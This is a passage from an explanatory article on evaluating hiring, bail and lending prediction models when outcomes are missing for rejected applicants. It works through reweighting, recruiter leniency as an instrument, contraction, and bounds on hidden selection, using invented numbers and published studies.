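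*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, raises the more philosophical problem that if someone had no chance of receiving the other decision, it is hard to say what their outcome under that decision means. For instance, if a company would never interview someone without a degree, it is unclear what standard that person would have to meet to pass the interview.

Adding variables doesn't always make it more credible that recruiters used only recorded information. For example, the recruiter who reads an application affects who gets an interview but may have nothing to do with the applicant's ability. If the analyst includes the recruiter as a variable, the analysis compares similar applicants only when the same recruiter read their applications. The remaining differences in interview decisions are then more likely to reflect something unrecorded about the applicants.

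Reweighting depends on recruiters being somewhat inconsistent, and Cowgill models mathematically how this helps. In the model, a recruiter is biased against the better of two types of candidate, but random influences such as mood sometimes lead the recruiter to choose the better type anyway. These random choices work like small experiments. Without them, an algorithm trained on the records would copy the recruiter's bias exactly, and would look very accurate at predicting past decisions.

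The amount of noise needed depends on the method. Cowgill's algorithm counts everyone without an interview as a failure. If q is how often the recruiter chooses the better type, and the pass rates are 40% and 25%, the algorithm favours the better type only if q × 40% is more than (1 − q) × 25%, which requires q to be above 38%. Reweighting corrects for how rarely the recruiter chose the better type, so it can work with a smaller q, but the estimate would then depend on fewer people.

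Parasurama and Ipeirotis use weights to estimate how hiring managers would have judged applicants rejected at the first screen. They say the results are unbiased as long as the selection process is noisy. That is true in Cowgill's model, where recruiters know nothing useful beyond the recorded information. In a real firm, recruiters' decisions can be noisy and also draw on useful private knowledge. Some interviewed applicants will then have similar records to rejected ones, but comparing the two groups is still biased because private knowledge also affected who was interviewed.

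### When recruiters all agree

Reweighting can fail even if the data contain everything recruiters knew. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that this is likely whenever experts decide by predicting the outcome, because the cases they find easiest to reject never receive an outcome, which leaves nobody to reweight. For example, defendants arrested for murder in New Hampshire may be ineligible for release before trial, so no judge's records would show how they behave when released.

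A model trained without the cases that experts always reject has to extrapolate to them. De-Arteaga and her co-authors tested this using records of calls to the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They altered the data so that call workers investigated only cases with a very high predicted chance of investigation, and were always right to reject the others. A model trained on the investigated cases misjudged many of the rejected ones, and tests on investigated cases alone did not reveal these errors.

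Their solution is to trust the experts where they agree. If a case has less than a 5% chance of investigation, the analyst treats the experts' rejection as the outcome, then uses ordinary weights for the remaining cases. This made little difference in the real hotline data, where workers rarely rejected cases that consistently.

The rule would be risky in hiring. At a company that interviews 5.4% of applicants, a large share of the pool probably has less than a 5% chance of an interview. Treating all these applicants as failures would repeat the labelling shortcut that Li and colleagues rejected. Recruiters also have limited interview slots, so they turn down many people who might pass, often only because someone else looked better.

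De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge in their later paper that experts may also agree because they share false beliefs or biases, and that the observed data alone can't show whether they are right. They also warn that apparent agreement may come from one person who handled all the cases of a certain kind. To detect this, they measure how much the predicted decision changes when one expert's past decisions count slightly more. A firm could use the same check to find out whether recruiters in general reject a certain kind of applicant or only one does.

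### Checks on what recruiters knew

A firm can start by comparing what recruiters could see in their hiring software with what the analyst's data contain. For each field, note or attachment, the analyst marks whether the data include it in full, in simplified form or not at all. The comparison should use the software as it was when the recruiters made their decisions. The analyst should also ask recruiters what they looked at outside the software.

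The next step is to recover the résumé text and turn the missing details into variables. A detail can bias the estimate only if it is related to both the interview decision and the outcome among applicants who otherwise look the same. The firm can check the relationship with the decision using all applicants, but it can check the relationship with the outcome only among interviewed applicants, where selection may have weakened or even reversed that relationship.

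The firm can also log recruiters' reasons for each new decision, but it shouldn't take them at face value. In Lerner and Bergman's experiment, recruiters most often said they rejected someone for a missing skill, but the strongest predictor of rejection was the lack of a top company on the résumé. It is safer to log facts, such as whether the recruiter phoned the applicant, searched for them online or received a request from a manager.

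Finally, the analyst can add the recovered fields and see whether the estimate changes. In the example, recording Python reduced the model's estimated yield by almost ten points. Some of that drop could be chance, because one group had only ten interviewed candidates, but it still shows that the original estimate was fragile. If adding several important fields barely changes the result, any fact still unrecorded would have to be unlike them to matter much. The analyst should check the effective sample size each time, because a few people with very large weights can also change the estimate.

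None of these checks can prove the assumption, because they cover only facts that someone thought to look for and could recover, and a recruiter may respond to a detail without being aware of it. Even with a complete list of what recruiters saw, we would not know how the 540 type B applicants would have done at interview. Better evidence would have to include outcomes for some similar applicants whom a more lenient recruiter interviewed but most recruiters would have turned down.

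## Comparing lenient and strict recruiters

Recruiters at the same firm often set different standards. A recruiter's leniency is the share of assigned applicants they send to interview. If the firm assigns applications at random, each recruiter reads a random sample of the same pool, so the more lenient recruiters interview some applicants whom stricter ones would have rejected. The data then include outcomes for these marginal candidates.

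### How marginal candidates perform

Suppose the firm in the invented example receives another 2,000 type B applications and assigns 1,000 at random to each of two recruiters.

| | Strict recruiter | Lenient recruiter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Interviewed | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Passed | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Pass rate | 40% | 30% | 20/100 = 20% |

Because the two groups of applicants are comparable, the lenient recruiter's 200 candidates should include about 100 whom the strict recruiter would also have chosen, and about 40 of those should pass. The other 100 are marginal candidates who account for the remaining 20 passes, so their pass rate is 20%. The firm can estimate the number of marginal candidates and their pass rate without knowing which of the 200 they are.

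The same calculation in terms of rates is

marginal pass rate = (difference in passes per applicant) / (difference in interviews per applicant) = (0.06 − 0.04) / (0.20 − 0.10) = 20%.

Applicants without an interview count as zero passes here because the calculation includes only the passes that each recruiter's decisions produced. The zero doesn't imply that they would have failed, unlike the shortcut of labelling rejected applicants as failures.

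Economists call leniency an instrument, or instrumental variable, because it changes who gets an interview but, with random assignment, is unrelated to how good the applicants are. With many recruiters, the analyst replaces the two differences with a regression that uses every recruiter's leniency. Using a recorded trait, such as having a master's degree, in place of passes gives the share of marginal candidates who have that trait.

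The estimate is less precise than 20 passes out of 100 would suggest. The 40 passes that the analyst subtracts come from a different group of applicants, so chance differences between the groups add to the error. The 95% interval runs from about 3% to 37%.

### Measuring leniency

An applicant's own result should not affect the measure of their recruiter's leniency. If it did, an outstanding applicant would make the recruiter look more lenient by getting an interview, and leniency would be related to applicant quality even under random assignment. The analyst therefore leaves that applicant out:

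leniency = (recruiter's interviews − I) / (recruiter's applicants − 1),

where I is 1 if this applicant got an interview and 0 if not. For the lenient recruiter above, this gives 199/999 for applicants with an interview and 200/999 for the rest, which is almost no difference. For a recruiter who read ten applications and approved one, it gives 0% for the approved applicant and 11% for the other nine.

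Li and colleagues call this the jackknife interview rate. They used only recruiters who had screened at least 50 applicants, which left 54 recruiters, two-thirds of those in their data. The company interviews about 5% of applicants, so a recruiter who screened 50 would typically approve only two or three, and some of the measured differences in leniency are due to chance.

Recruiters may also work on different kinds of jobs, and a job that attracts stronger applicants could make its recruiters look lenient. Li and colleagues compared recruiters after adjusting for the type, level and location of the job. The recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency had a 50% higher interview rate than the one at the 25th, for example 6% of applicants compared with 4%. This gap is much smaller than in the invented example.

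### Checking the assumptions

The calculation assumes that the firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random, that recruiters affect outcomes only by deciding who gets an interview, and that they rank applicants in a consistent order.

Checking random assignment starts with finding out how the firm allocated applications. A rota is fairly safe, but assignment isn't random if a manager sends difficult cases to an experienced recruiter. The analyst can then test whether lenient and strict recruiters received similar applicants. Li and colleagues did this for 37,662 applications and found that leniency was not significantly related to applicants' race and ethnicity, gender, referral status or master's degrees. The largest difference was in the share of referred applicants, which was 1.1 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in leniency, with a margin of error of about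 2.5 points. Leniency strongly predicted who got an interview, which the method requires.

**The recruiter must have no other effect on the outcome.** This assumption fails if lenient recruiters coach their candidates or recommend them to the interviewers. Suppose the lenient recruiter's coaching raises the pass rate of all 200 candidates by five points, which adds ten passes. The calculation attributes all ten to the marginal candidates, so their estimated pass rate rises from 20% to 30%. A shortage of vacancies can lower the estimate instead. If each recruiter's candidates compete for the same number of offers, the lenient recruiter's candidates will pass less often even if they are just as good.

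A firm can look for such effects among applicants whom nearly every recruiter would interview, since their results should not depend on who read their applications. There may be few such applicants in hiring, so it also helps to check whether recruiters deal with candidates after the screen and whether interviewers know who approved them. At the company in the study, recruiters never interacted with applicants, which rules out coaching.

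Consistent ordering means that the lenient recruiter would interview everyone the strict one would, plus some others. Suppose instead that the lenient recruiter would reject 20 of the strict recruiter's choices, half of whom would pass, and interview 120 others, a quarter of whom would pass. The lenient recruiter gains 30 passes and loses 10, which is a net gain of 20 passes from 100 more interviews. The calculation therefore still gives 20%, although 25% of the 120 added candidates would pass.

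Recruiters are unlikely to agree perfectly. The estimate can still be a meaningful weighted average if each applicant's chance of an interview tends to rise with the leniency of the recruiter. Li and colleagues tested this in three ways:

- They checked whether leniency raised the chance of an interview in each demographic and educational group. It did, although the estimate for Hispanic applicants was smaller and less certain.
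- They trained one model on strict recruiters' decisions and another on lenient recruiters' decisions, then used both to score the same applicants. The scores had a correlation of 0.69, so the two groups had similar but not identical preferences.
- They trained a model to predict hiring using only candidates whom lenient recruiters had chosen. Its predictions were also accurate for candidates whom strict recruiters had chosen, which suggests that neither group made much better use of unrecorded facts.

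The first two tests cover only preferences based on recorded information. The third also provides evidence about unrecorded information, but only through the outcomes of interviewed candidates.

### Testing for selection on unobservables

Comparing recruiters can also show whether the assumption behind reweighting is wrong. In the example, all 2,000 applicants are type B and look identical in the firm's records. If the recruiters had chosen among them without using anything that predicts success, their pass rates would differ only by chance. Instead, the strict recruiter's pass rate is 40% and the lenient recruiter's is 30%. This suggests that both can recognize stronger applicants and that the lenient one also selects weaker ones.

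Reweighting based on the strict recruiter's results would apply a 40% pass rate to all type B applicants, but the next 100 applicants pass at about 20%, and the rest may do worse. If all the others also passed at 20%, the overall rate for type B would be 22%. The yield of the model from the original example would then be 22.5%, well below the reweighted estimate of 37.3% and the recruiters' 29.1%.

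Li and colleagues found no such decline at the company they studied. Candidates chosen by strict recruiters were no more likely to be hired than those chosen by lenient ones. If anything, the hiring rate rose slightly with leniency. The pattern was similar whether or not the researchers adjusted for applicants' education, work history and demographics. They concluded that strict recruiters were no better at selecting applicants, whether on recorded or unrecorded facts.

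The result supports reweighting for applicants near the recruiters' cutoff for an interview. If interviewing more people did not lower the hiring rate, the next few candidates were probably about as good as those already chosen. But leniency in the study ranged only from zero to about 30%, so even the most lenient recruiters rejected most of their applicants. The comparison provides no outcomes for applicants whom every recruiter would reject.

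The earlier scenario in which recruiters recognize hopeless applicants shows why this matters. At the same proportions, 773 of every 1,000 type B applicants have no chance of passing, and 40% of the other 227 would pass. Suppose both recruiters reject the 773 and choose at random from the rest. The strict recruiter's 100 interviews produce 40 passes and the lenient recruiter's 200 produce 80. Both have a pass rate of 40%, but only 9% of all type B applicants would pass. This test can't detect that the recruiters are using unobservables very effectively, because the pass rate doesn't change with leniency.

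A flat relation can also be misleading if lenient recruiters are better judges, since their skill could offset the effect of going further down the list. Errors in measuring leniency flatten the relation too. The sample may also be too small to detect a modest decline. With 2,275 interviews and a hiring rate of about 10%, comparing the more lenient half with the stricter half would give a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, even if candidates' results were independent.

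### Following the model in borderline cases

The same method can test a limited use of a screening model. The firm keeps its recruiters but asks them to be lenient with applicants the model scores highly and strict with those it scores poorly, which changes the decision only for marginal candidates. If high-scoring marginal candidates do better than low-scoring ones, the firm can raise its yield by following the model in borderline cases.

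For both the supervised model and the exploring model, Li and colleagues split applicants at the median model score and estimated how marginal candidates did in each half. The margins of error for the differences below treat the two halves as independent.

| Model and outcome | Low-scoring marginal candidates | High-scoring marginal candidates | Difference in points (95% margin) |
|---|---|---|---|
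| Supervised, hired | 5.6% | 8.5% | 2.9 (± 5.1) |
| Exploring, hired | 6.3% | 8.5% | 2.2 (± 5.6) |
| Supervised, received an offer | 11.1% | 18.3% | 7.2 (± 8.0) |
| Exploring, received an offer | 10.8% | 16.8% | 6.0 (± 8.0) |

High-scoring candidates did better in every row, but none of the differences is statistically significant on its own. The four rows also cover largely the same applicants, so their results are not independent. If the estimate in the first row is correct, replacing 100 low-scoring marginal candidates with 100 high-scoring ones would produce about three more hires.

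The two models would have different effects on diversity. Among marginal candidates, 4.5% of those with high scores from the supervised model were Black or Hispanic, compared with 13.9% of those with low scores. For the exploring model, the figures were 9.8% and 6.9%.

These estimates are somewhat inconsistent with the flat relation between leniency and hiring. If yield does not change as recruiters become more lenient, marginal candidates should do as well as the average interviewee. But every rate in the table is below the averages for all interviewees, 10.2% for hiring and 18.9% for offers. The difference may be due to chance or to how the two analyses weighted recruiters and jobs. Recruiters may also have been somewhat better at choosing applicants than the flat relation suggests.

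The results also provide little evidence about the 32% hiring yield that Li and colleagues estimated for the supervised model by reweighting. "High-scoring" here means the top half of applicants, while the model would interview only about the top 6%. Those applicants may be much better than the top half overall, but most are not marginal candidates, so this method can't confirm how they would perform.

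### Contraction

The bail researchers behind *The Selective Labels Problem* used differences in leniency in another way. Their method, contraction, starts with the decisions of the most lenient judge and lets a model make them stricter. It works as follows:

1. Find the judge who releases the largest share of defendants, and take all of that judge's cases.
2. Use the model to rank the released defendants by risk.
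3. Move the riskiest from release to detention until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge.
4. Compare the number of failures among those still released with the number among the stricter judge's releases.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 90 fail to appear in court. A stricter judge releases 800 of a comparable 1,000, and 72 fail to appear. The model selects the 100 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900, and 30 of them fail to appear. The remaining 800 include 60 who fail to appear, 12 fewer than among the stricter judge's 800.

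Every outcome in this comparison is observed, because the model only removes people whom the lenient judge released. The comparison still works if the judges know things that are missing from the data, because random assignment makes their cases comparable. Contraction also doesn't require judges to rank defendants in the same order, because it doesn't involve identifying the marginal ones. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) reports that other researchers have extended the approach to immigration detention, using differences in release rates between prisons.

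The comparison tests the lenient judge and the model together, since the model can only select from defendants the judge released. In bail this is a small restriction. The lenient judge detained only 100 of the 1,000 defendants, so if the model chose 800 from the full group, at most 100 of its choices would lack outcomes.

This restriction is severe in hiring. The lenient recruiter in the example interviewed 200 of 1,000 applicants. A model choosing 100 people on its own could take all of them from the 800 whom that recruiter rejected, but contraction would make it choose from the 200. The test can therefore show whether the model is good at rejecting people recruiters chose to interview, but not whether it finds good people they overlooked. Finding those people may be the firm's main reason for buying the model.

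The proposed model in the invented example would do badly under contraction. It uses only an applicant's type, so it can't rank 200 type B candidates. Cutting the list to 100 at random would leave about 30 passes, compared with the strict recruiter's 40. A model that used more of the application would have to keep more than 40 of the 60 successful candidates to do better than the strict recruiter. Contraction also can't test the proposed model at the interview rate the firm has in mind, because the model would interview 30% of type B applicants and the lenient recruiter interviewed only 20%.

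Contraction can still be useful to an employer willing to combine recruiters' judgment with the model. The firm could ask all its recruiters to be lenient and then use the model to shorten their lists, and contraction measures the yield of that process. The analyst should use a lenient recruiter with many applicants, or combine several lenient recruiters, because the highest interview rate among recruiters with few applicants may be due to chance.

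### When several recruiters give an exact answer

A firm would often like to know how accurate a model is for all applicants, including those whom every recruiter rejected. Chen and colleagues worked out when differences between decision-makers are enough to determine this exactly. Their formula, in the notation used here, with Z for the assigned recruiter's leniency, is

pass rate of all applicants of kind x = Cov(I × Y, Z | X = x) / Cov(I, Z | X = x).

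Cov is covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. With two recruiters, the formula reduces to the marginal-candidate calculation, so in the example it gives 0.02/0.10 = 20%. But the claim is much stronger, because the 20% now applies to all type B applicants, not only the marginal ones.

For this to be correct, marginal candidates must be typical of everyone with the same recorded information. Chen and colleagues express this as a condition on unobservables. Among applicants with the same recorded information, those more likely to pass must not gain systematically more or less from getting a lenient recruiter. They prove that the formula is correct if and only if this condition holds, and give three cases in which it does.

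In one case, the recorded information contains everything useful for predicting the outcome. In another, the hidden facts that influence recruiters are independent of those that influence success. In either case, strict and lenient recruiters would have the same pass rate among similar applicants. The example's pass rates of 40% and 30% are evidence against both, although a gap of that size could be due to chance.

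In the remaining case, recruiters can recognize good applicants, but a lenient recruiter must raise everyone's chance of an interview by the same number of percentage points. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 type B applicants would pass. The strict recruiter interviews 20% of those 200 and 7.5% of the other 800, for 40 passes and 60 failures. The lenient recruiter interviews 30% and 17.5%, for 60 passes and 140 failures. Both chances rise by ten points, so the 100 extra interviews go to a representative group and the formula correctly gives a pass rate of 20%.

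Recruiters who work down a ranked list don't raise every applicant's chance of an interview equally when they are more lenient. They interview the next people on the list, which makes no difference to those at the bottom. If the ranking is any good, the pass rate of these marginal candidates would then overestimate the pass rate of the whole pool. Li and colleagues found that a lenient recruiter raised applicants' chance of an interview by about the same amount at every level of model score. This is somewhat encouraging, but the increase needs to be equal across hidden differences between applicants with the same recorded information, and the scores can't reveal those differences.

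### When they give only a range

Chen and colleagues consider the condition for an exact answer too strong for many real applications. Without it, an analyst can still use data from several recruiters to narrow the range of possible answers. The lenient recruiter found 60 people who passed among 1,000, so the pass rate for type B is at least 6%. If all 800 people without an interview would also have passed, the rate would be 86%. The strict recruiter's results give a wider range, from 4% to 94%. Because both groups came from the same pool, the analyst can combine the highest lower limit with the lowest upper limit, which gives 6% to 86%. Chen and colleagues prove that no narrower range is possible without further assumptions.

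If a model predicts that every type B applicant would fail, its error rate for type B is the share who would pass. That share is 20% if the condition for an exact answer holds. Otherwise, it could be anywhere from 6% to 86%, even before allowing for chance.

The range is never wider than the share of applicants whom the most lenient decision-maker rejected. A judge who releases 90% of defendants leaves a range of at most ten points, but a recruiter who interviews 20% of applicants can leave a range of up to 80 points. In the original example, even if type A's pass rate is known to be 25%, a range of 6% to 86% for type B means the proposed model's yield could be anywhere from about 9% to 75%, so we can't tell whether it would beat the recruiters' 29.1%.

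Even when the exact formula is valid, its result can be hard to estimate accurately. The formula divides by the difference in interview rates, so a small difference magnifies any error. An error of one pass per 1,000 applicants changes the result by one percentage point when the interview rates are 10% and 20%, but by five points when they are 4% and 6%.

Chen and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained models on 10,459 home loans with known repayment results. They simulated ten loan officers with different standards, assigned applications to them at random and hid the results of the loans the officers rejected. Models trained using the range were more accurate than those trained using the exact formula, even when the condition for an exact answer held. The advantage over ordinary training on approved loans grew as hidden information influenced the officers' decisions more strongly.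 Inverse propensity weights made little difference, as expected when selection depends on something missing from the data.

To narrow the range, a firm needs to either justify a limit on how much rejected applicants could differ from interviewed ones, or interview more of the people its recruiters would normally reject.

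## Calculating how far hidden selection could change the result

The reweighted estimate of the proposed model's yield, 37.3%, assumes that applicants the recruiters rejected would pass as often as interviewed applicants of the same type. A firm that doubts this can report a range instead. It first calculates the range using only its records, then narrows it by limiting how much the rejected applicants could plausibly differ from the interviewed ones.

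### From worst-case to restricted ranges

In the invented example, recruiters also interviewed about 34 of the model's 220 picks, with an expected 11.2 passes. The other 186 picks, 24 of type A and 162 of type B, have no outcome. The model's yield is 11.2/220, or 5.1%, if all 186 would fail, and 197.2/220, or 89.6%, if all would pass.

These are worst-case bounds, which Rambachan and colleagues trace to work by the economist Charles Manski. They hold regardless of what the recruiters knew, but they are too wide to show whether the model would beat the recruiters' 29.1%.

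To narrow the range, the firm has to assume something about the 186. Suppose that applicants without an interview would pass at between half and all of the rate of interviewed applicants of the same type. The model's picks would then produce at least

11.2 + 24 × 12.5% + 162 × 20% = 46.6 passes,

which raises the lower end of the range to 21.2%. The upper end is the reweighted estimate, 37.3%. Other limits give other ranges.

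| Pass rate without an interview, relative to interviewees of the same type | Type A | Type B | Model's yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0–100% | 0–100% | 5.1–89.6% |
| Half to one and a half times | 12.5–37.5% | 20–60% | 21.2–53.4% |
| Half to equal | 12.5–25% | 20–40% | 21.2–37.3% |
| Three-quarters to equal | 18.8–25% | 30–40% | 29.2–37.3% |
| Equal | 25% | 40% | 37.3% |

The range from half to one and a half times allows for the possibility that recruiters favoured weaker applicants. Under the half-to-equal limit, type B accounts for 14.7 of the 16.1 points between the lowest and highest results, so the firm would gain most from learning more about that type.

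### The breakdown value

The firm can also calculate the breakdown value, which is the amount of hidden selection at which the model stops beating the recruiters.

Suppose first that type A applicants who weren't interviewed would pass at 25%, the same rate as those who were. The model then gets 10 passes from type A and 7.2 from the type B picks whom recruiters also interviewed. To match the recruiters' 64 passes, it needs another 46.8 from the remaining 162 type B picks, a pass rate of 46.8/162, or 28.9%. The model beats the recruiters only if type B applicants who weren't interviewed would pass at a higher rate than this, which is 72% of the rate among those interviewed. If the pass rate for type A applicants who weren't interviewed is also lower by the same proportion, the breakdown value is about 75%.

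This calculation treats the interviewees' pass rates as exact, although only 60 interviewees were type B. Once we allow for chance, the model's lead is statistically significant only if the type B applicants who weren't interviewed would pass at about 98% or more of the interviewees' rate, so almost any hidden selection would make the result inconclusive.

Hidden selection would have to be much stronger to erase the advantage implied by the 32% hiring yield that Li and colleagues estimated for their supervised model. Suppose, as before, that about 130 of the model's 2,275 picks have outcomes. The model would still match the recruiters' 10% if the company would hire only 9% of the rest, little more than a quarter of the rate among those interviewed. This figure is rough because it depends on so few outcomes.

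### A general framework

Rambachan and colleagues build their framework on the outcome gap described earlier. For applicants of kind x, it is

δ(x) = E[Y | I = 0, X = x] − E[Y | I = 1, X = x].

The analyst sets a lower and an upper limit on the gap, which can differ between kinds of applicant. The average outcome for all applicants of that kind is

E[Y | X = x] = E[Y | I = 1, X = x] + P(I = 0 | X = x) × δ(x).

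For type B, the half-to-equal limit puts δ between −0.20 and 0, so the overall pass rate is between 22% (0.40 − 0.90 × 0.20) and 40%. Setting δ to zero assumes no selection on unobservables, and using the widest possible limits gives the worst-case bounds. The limits can also come from differences between recruiters or from a substitute outcome.

The analyst can then turn these limits into a range for a measure of the model's performance. This is simple for measures such as yield or mean squared error, because the analyst can set the outcomes for each kind of applicant to whichever limit gives the highest or lowest result. It is harder for the share of good applicants that the model would pick, because the total number of good applicants is also unknown.

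In the example, the half-to-equal limit allows 70 to 100 good applicants of type A and 132 to 240 of type B. The model selects 10% of type A and 30% of type B, so it selects between 21.4% and 25.5% of all good applicants. The share is highest when 70 type A and 240 type B applicants are good, and lowest when 100 type A and 132 type B applicants are. With thousands of kinds of applicant, the analyst can't check every combination by hand, so Rambachan and colleagues use linear programming to find the highest and lowest values. Their estimators also use a doubly robust correction.

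### Loan applications in Australia

Rambachan and colleagues applied the framework to 372,346 personal loan applications made to Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. The bank funded about a third of them, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. Applications went unfunded when the bank refused them or the applicant turned down the bank's terms.

Researchers trained a credit score on funded applications and asked how accurate it would be for all applicants. They assumed that unfunded applicants were at least as likely to default as similar funded ones, then varied how much more likely the unfunded applicants could be to default.

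| Measure | No hidden selection | Highest relative default rate allowed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.143 | 2 times | 0.138–0.182 |
| AUC, all applicants | 0.637 | 1.5 times | 0.575–0.705 |
| AUC, income above the median | 0.603 | 1.25 times | 0.567–0.653 |
| AUC, income below the median | 0.616 | 1.25 times | 0.581–0.654 |

The comparison between income groups depends on the measure. Assuming no hidden selection, the mean squared error was about 24% higher for applicants with below-median incomes (0.169) than for those with higher incomes (0.136). The ranges for the two groups overlap only if unfunded applicants could be at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones. The groups' AUCs were almost equal assuming no hidden selection, and their AUC ranges overlap almost completely at a ratio of 1.25.

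Overlap at 1.69 means only that the two groups' errors could be equal at that point, mainly if hidden selection was strong among higher-income applicants and weak among lower-income ones. Whether that is plausible depends on why people in each group didn't take out loans.

The errors are surprisingly large, since predicting a 2% risk for everyone would give a mean squared error of only about 0.02 on the funded loans. The example is therefore more useful for showing how an assumption affects a comparison than for judging credit scores in general.

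The assumption also affects whom a lender would approve. Rambachan and colleagues built a second score that allowed unfunded applicants to have up to twice the default rate of similar funded ones. A lender that funded only the safest third of applications would change its decision on 10.1% of them if it switched to this score.

### Comparing error rates between groups

An employer may want to check that a model doesn't screen out good applicants from one group more often than from another. Hidden selection can distort this comparison if recruiters treated the groups differently.

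Suppose two groups have 1,000 applicants each. In each group, the model recommends 500 people, of whom 40% would pass, and rejects 500, of whom 20% would pass. It therefore rejects 100 of the 300 applicants in each group who would pass, or 33%.

The firm's records come from recruiters who worked without the model. In each group, they interviewed 50 applicants the model would recommend and 50 it would reject. They chose applicants at random, except that group 2 applicants the model would reject also had to meet an extra requirement that the data do not record. Of the 50 they interviewed under that requirement, 30% passed.

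| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, of 50 the model would recommend | 20 | 20 |
| Passed, of 50 the model would reject | 10 | 15 |
| Apparent share of good applicants missed | 33% | 43% |
| True share missed | 33% | 33% |

The model looks worse for group 2 only because the recruiters set a higher bar for some of its members. Reweighting wouldn't help, because the recruiters interviewed the same share of applicants in every cell.

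The opposite can happen too. Suppose only 10% of the group 2 applicants the model rejects would pass, but recruiters chose stronger ones to interview, and 20% of those passed. The model would then appear to miss 33% of good applicants in both groups, when the true figure for group 2 is 20%.

Applying the half-to-equal limit to the figures in the table gives a missed share of 22% to 48% for group 1 and 29% to 58% for group 2. The two ranges start to overlap once applicants without an interview could pass at about 80% of the interviewees' rate. A firm that found the apparent gap of ten points could conclude that the model treats group 2 worse only if it could rule out that much hidden selection.

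Requiring equal results among the people a firm selects can make wider inequality between groups harder to see. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that a decision rule can learn to accept similarly qualified people from each group while the groups as a whole remain unequal.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* compares a firm's algorithm with every possible alternative. An algorithm is on the accuracy–fairness frontier if no alternative improves accuracy for any group, or fairness, without making another of these worse. The comparison matters in US employment law because even a job-related selection procedure is unlawful if an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory impact.

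Missing outcomes affect the error rates of both the algorithm and its alternatives, so an analyst has to use the same assumed outcomes when comparing them. The paper solves this problem without assuming any limit on hidden selection, provided that accuracy is the share of correct decisions and fairness is the difference in selection rates. If the records show that the current algorithm can't be on the frontier, the method constructs a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

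Firms that interview few applicants will probably not get such a clear result. In the invented example, the records alone show only that type B's pass rate is between 4% and 94%, which isn't enough to tell whether interviewing type B applicants would be the right decision more often than rejecting them.

### Very large errors

A model with a low average error can still make a few very bad predictions, such as giving someone who would pass easily almost no chance of passing. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) derives ranges for the average error among a model's worst predictions, for example the worst 5%. The method limits how much the odds of the outcome (the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't) can differ between people with and without a recorded outcome.

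Mansouri used 390,644 loan applications made to LendingClub in 2012, of which 53,367 led to loans with known repayment results. The table shows the average squared error among the worst 5% of predictions by three models. The third model is a logistic regression that gives defaults double weight in training.

| Model | Issued loans only | All applicants, no hidden selection | All applicants, odds up to twice or half as high |
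|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.795 | 0.733 | 0.703–0.759 |
| Logistic regression | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.770–0.831 |
| Default-weighted | 0.661 | 0.813 | 0.782–0.833 |

The default-weighted model looks best by a wide margin on issued loans but worst on all applicants, even before allowing for hidden selection. Gradient boosting keeps its lead over ordinary logistic regression until the odds can differ by a factor of about 2.2. For the worst 10% of predictions, it keeps that lead only until the factor reaches about 1.4.

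The estimates for all applicants rely heavily on extrapolation. Nearly half of the applicants had recorded credit scores below the lender's minimum, and none of them received a loan.

Mansouri also tested the method on the issued loans alone, hiding about 55% of the known outcomes in a way that depended on whether the borrower repaid. Under the assumption of no hidden selection, the analysis ranked the models in all 120 comparisons and got 16 wrong. With the correct limit on hidden selection, it ranked them in only 37 comparisons but got none wrong. Even with that limit, the estimated ranges often missed the true error until Mansouri widened them to allow for chance.

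### Choosing a defensible limit

A range is only as credible as the limit on hidden selection used to calculate it. A firm should choose that limit before it sees which values favour the model, and also report the results for several other limits.

One way to choose how much hidden selection to allow for is to measure the effect of leaving out an important fact that the firm did record. In the example, when the firm recorded which type B applicants listed Python, their pass rates implied that the 540 without an interview would pass at about 26.7%. That is two-thirds of the 40% the firm would otherwise have assumed, and it is below the breakdown value of 28.9%. Another unrecorded fact as important as Python could therefore change the conclusion by itself. The firm has reason to allow for at least that much hidden selection, although the next missing fact could matter more or less.

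Differences between recruiters provide another benchmark. In the earlier example, marginal candidates passed at half the rate of the candidates the strict recruiter chose. This suggests a lower limit of half or less, because applicants whom even the lenient recruiter rejected might do worse.

The firm can also ask experienced recruiters for a plausible range of pass rates, without telling them the breakdown value. Mansouri gives a formula for converting this range into a limit on how far the odds can differ. If the recruiters think 20% to 40% of type B applicants who weren't interviewed would pass, the lowest odds are 0.25, compared with 0.67 among those interviewed. The limit must then allow the odds to differ by a factor of 2.7. This exceeds the breakdown value of 1.6 on the same scale, so the comparison would remain unresolved.

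It matters whether a limit is stated in terms of probability or odds. If the interviewees' rate is 40%, "twice as likely" means 80%, but twice the odds means 57%. The difference is small for rare outcomes such as loan defaults but large for interview results.

Some other methods assume a limit on how much hidden facts could have affected the decision rather than the outcome. Rambachan and colleagues say such a limit can be hard to reason about when people made the decisions. It is probably easier for a hiring team to discuss how often rejected applicants would have passed than how far some unknown fact changed their odds of an interview. Analysts who prefer to limit the effect on the decision can still convert that limit into one on outcomes.

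The limit also depends on what the firm has recorded, because it applies to applicants with the same recorded information. A gap that is plausible when the data contain only an applicant's type may be too large once they include skills and employers. A firm that starts recording more about applicants should therefore reconsider the limit as well as the estimate.

### When the range is too wide to decide

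A range of 21.2% to 37.3% doesn't settle whether a firm should adopt the model, but the uncertainty exists whether or not the firm reports it. In Mansouri's simulations, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 people reduced the average width of the reported range from 0.614 to 0.147. About 0.095 of the width came from the missing outcomes, and collecting more of the same data would not have reduced it.

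Some ranges are wider than they need to be because analysts calculate them separately for the model and the recruiters. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues instead calculate a range for the difference between the two in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (2024). This removes the uncertainty that comes from people whom both would treat the same way.

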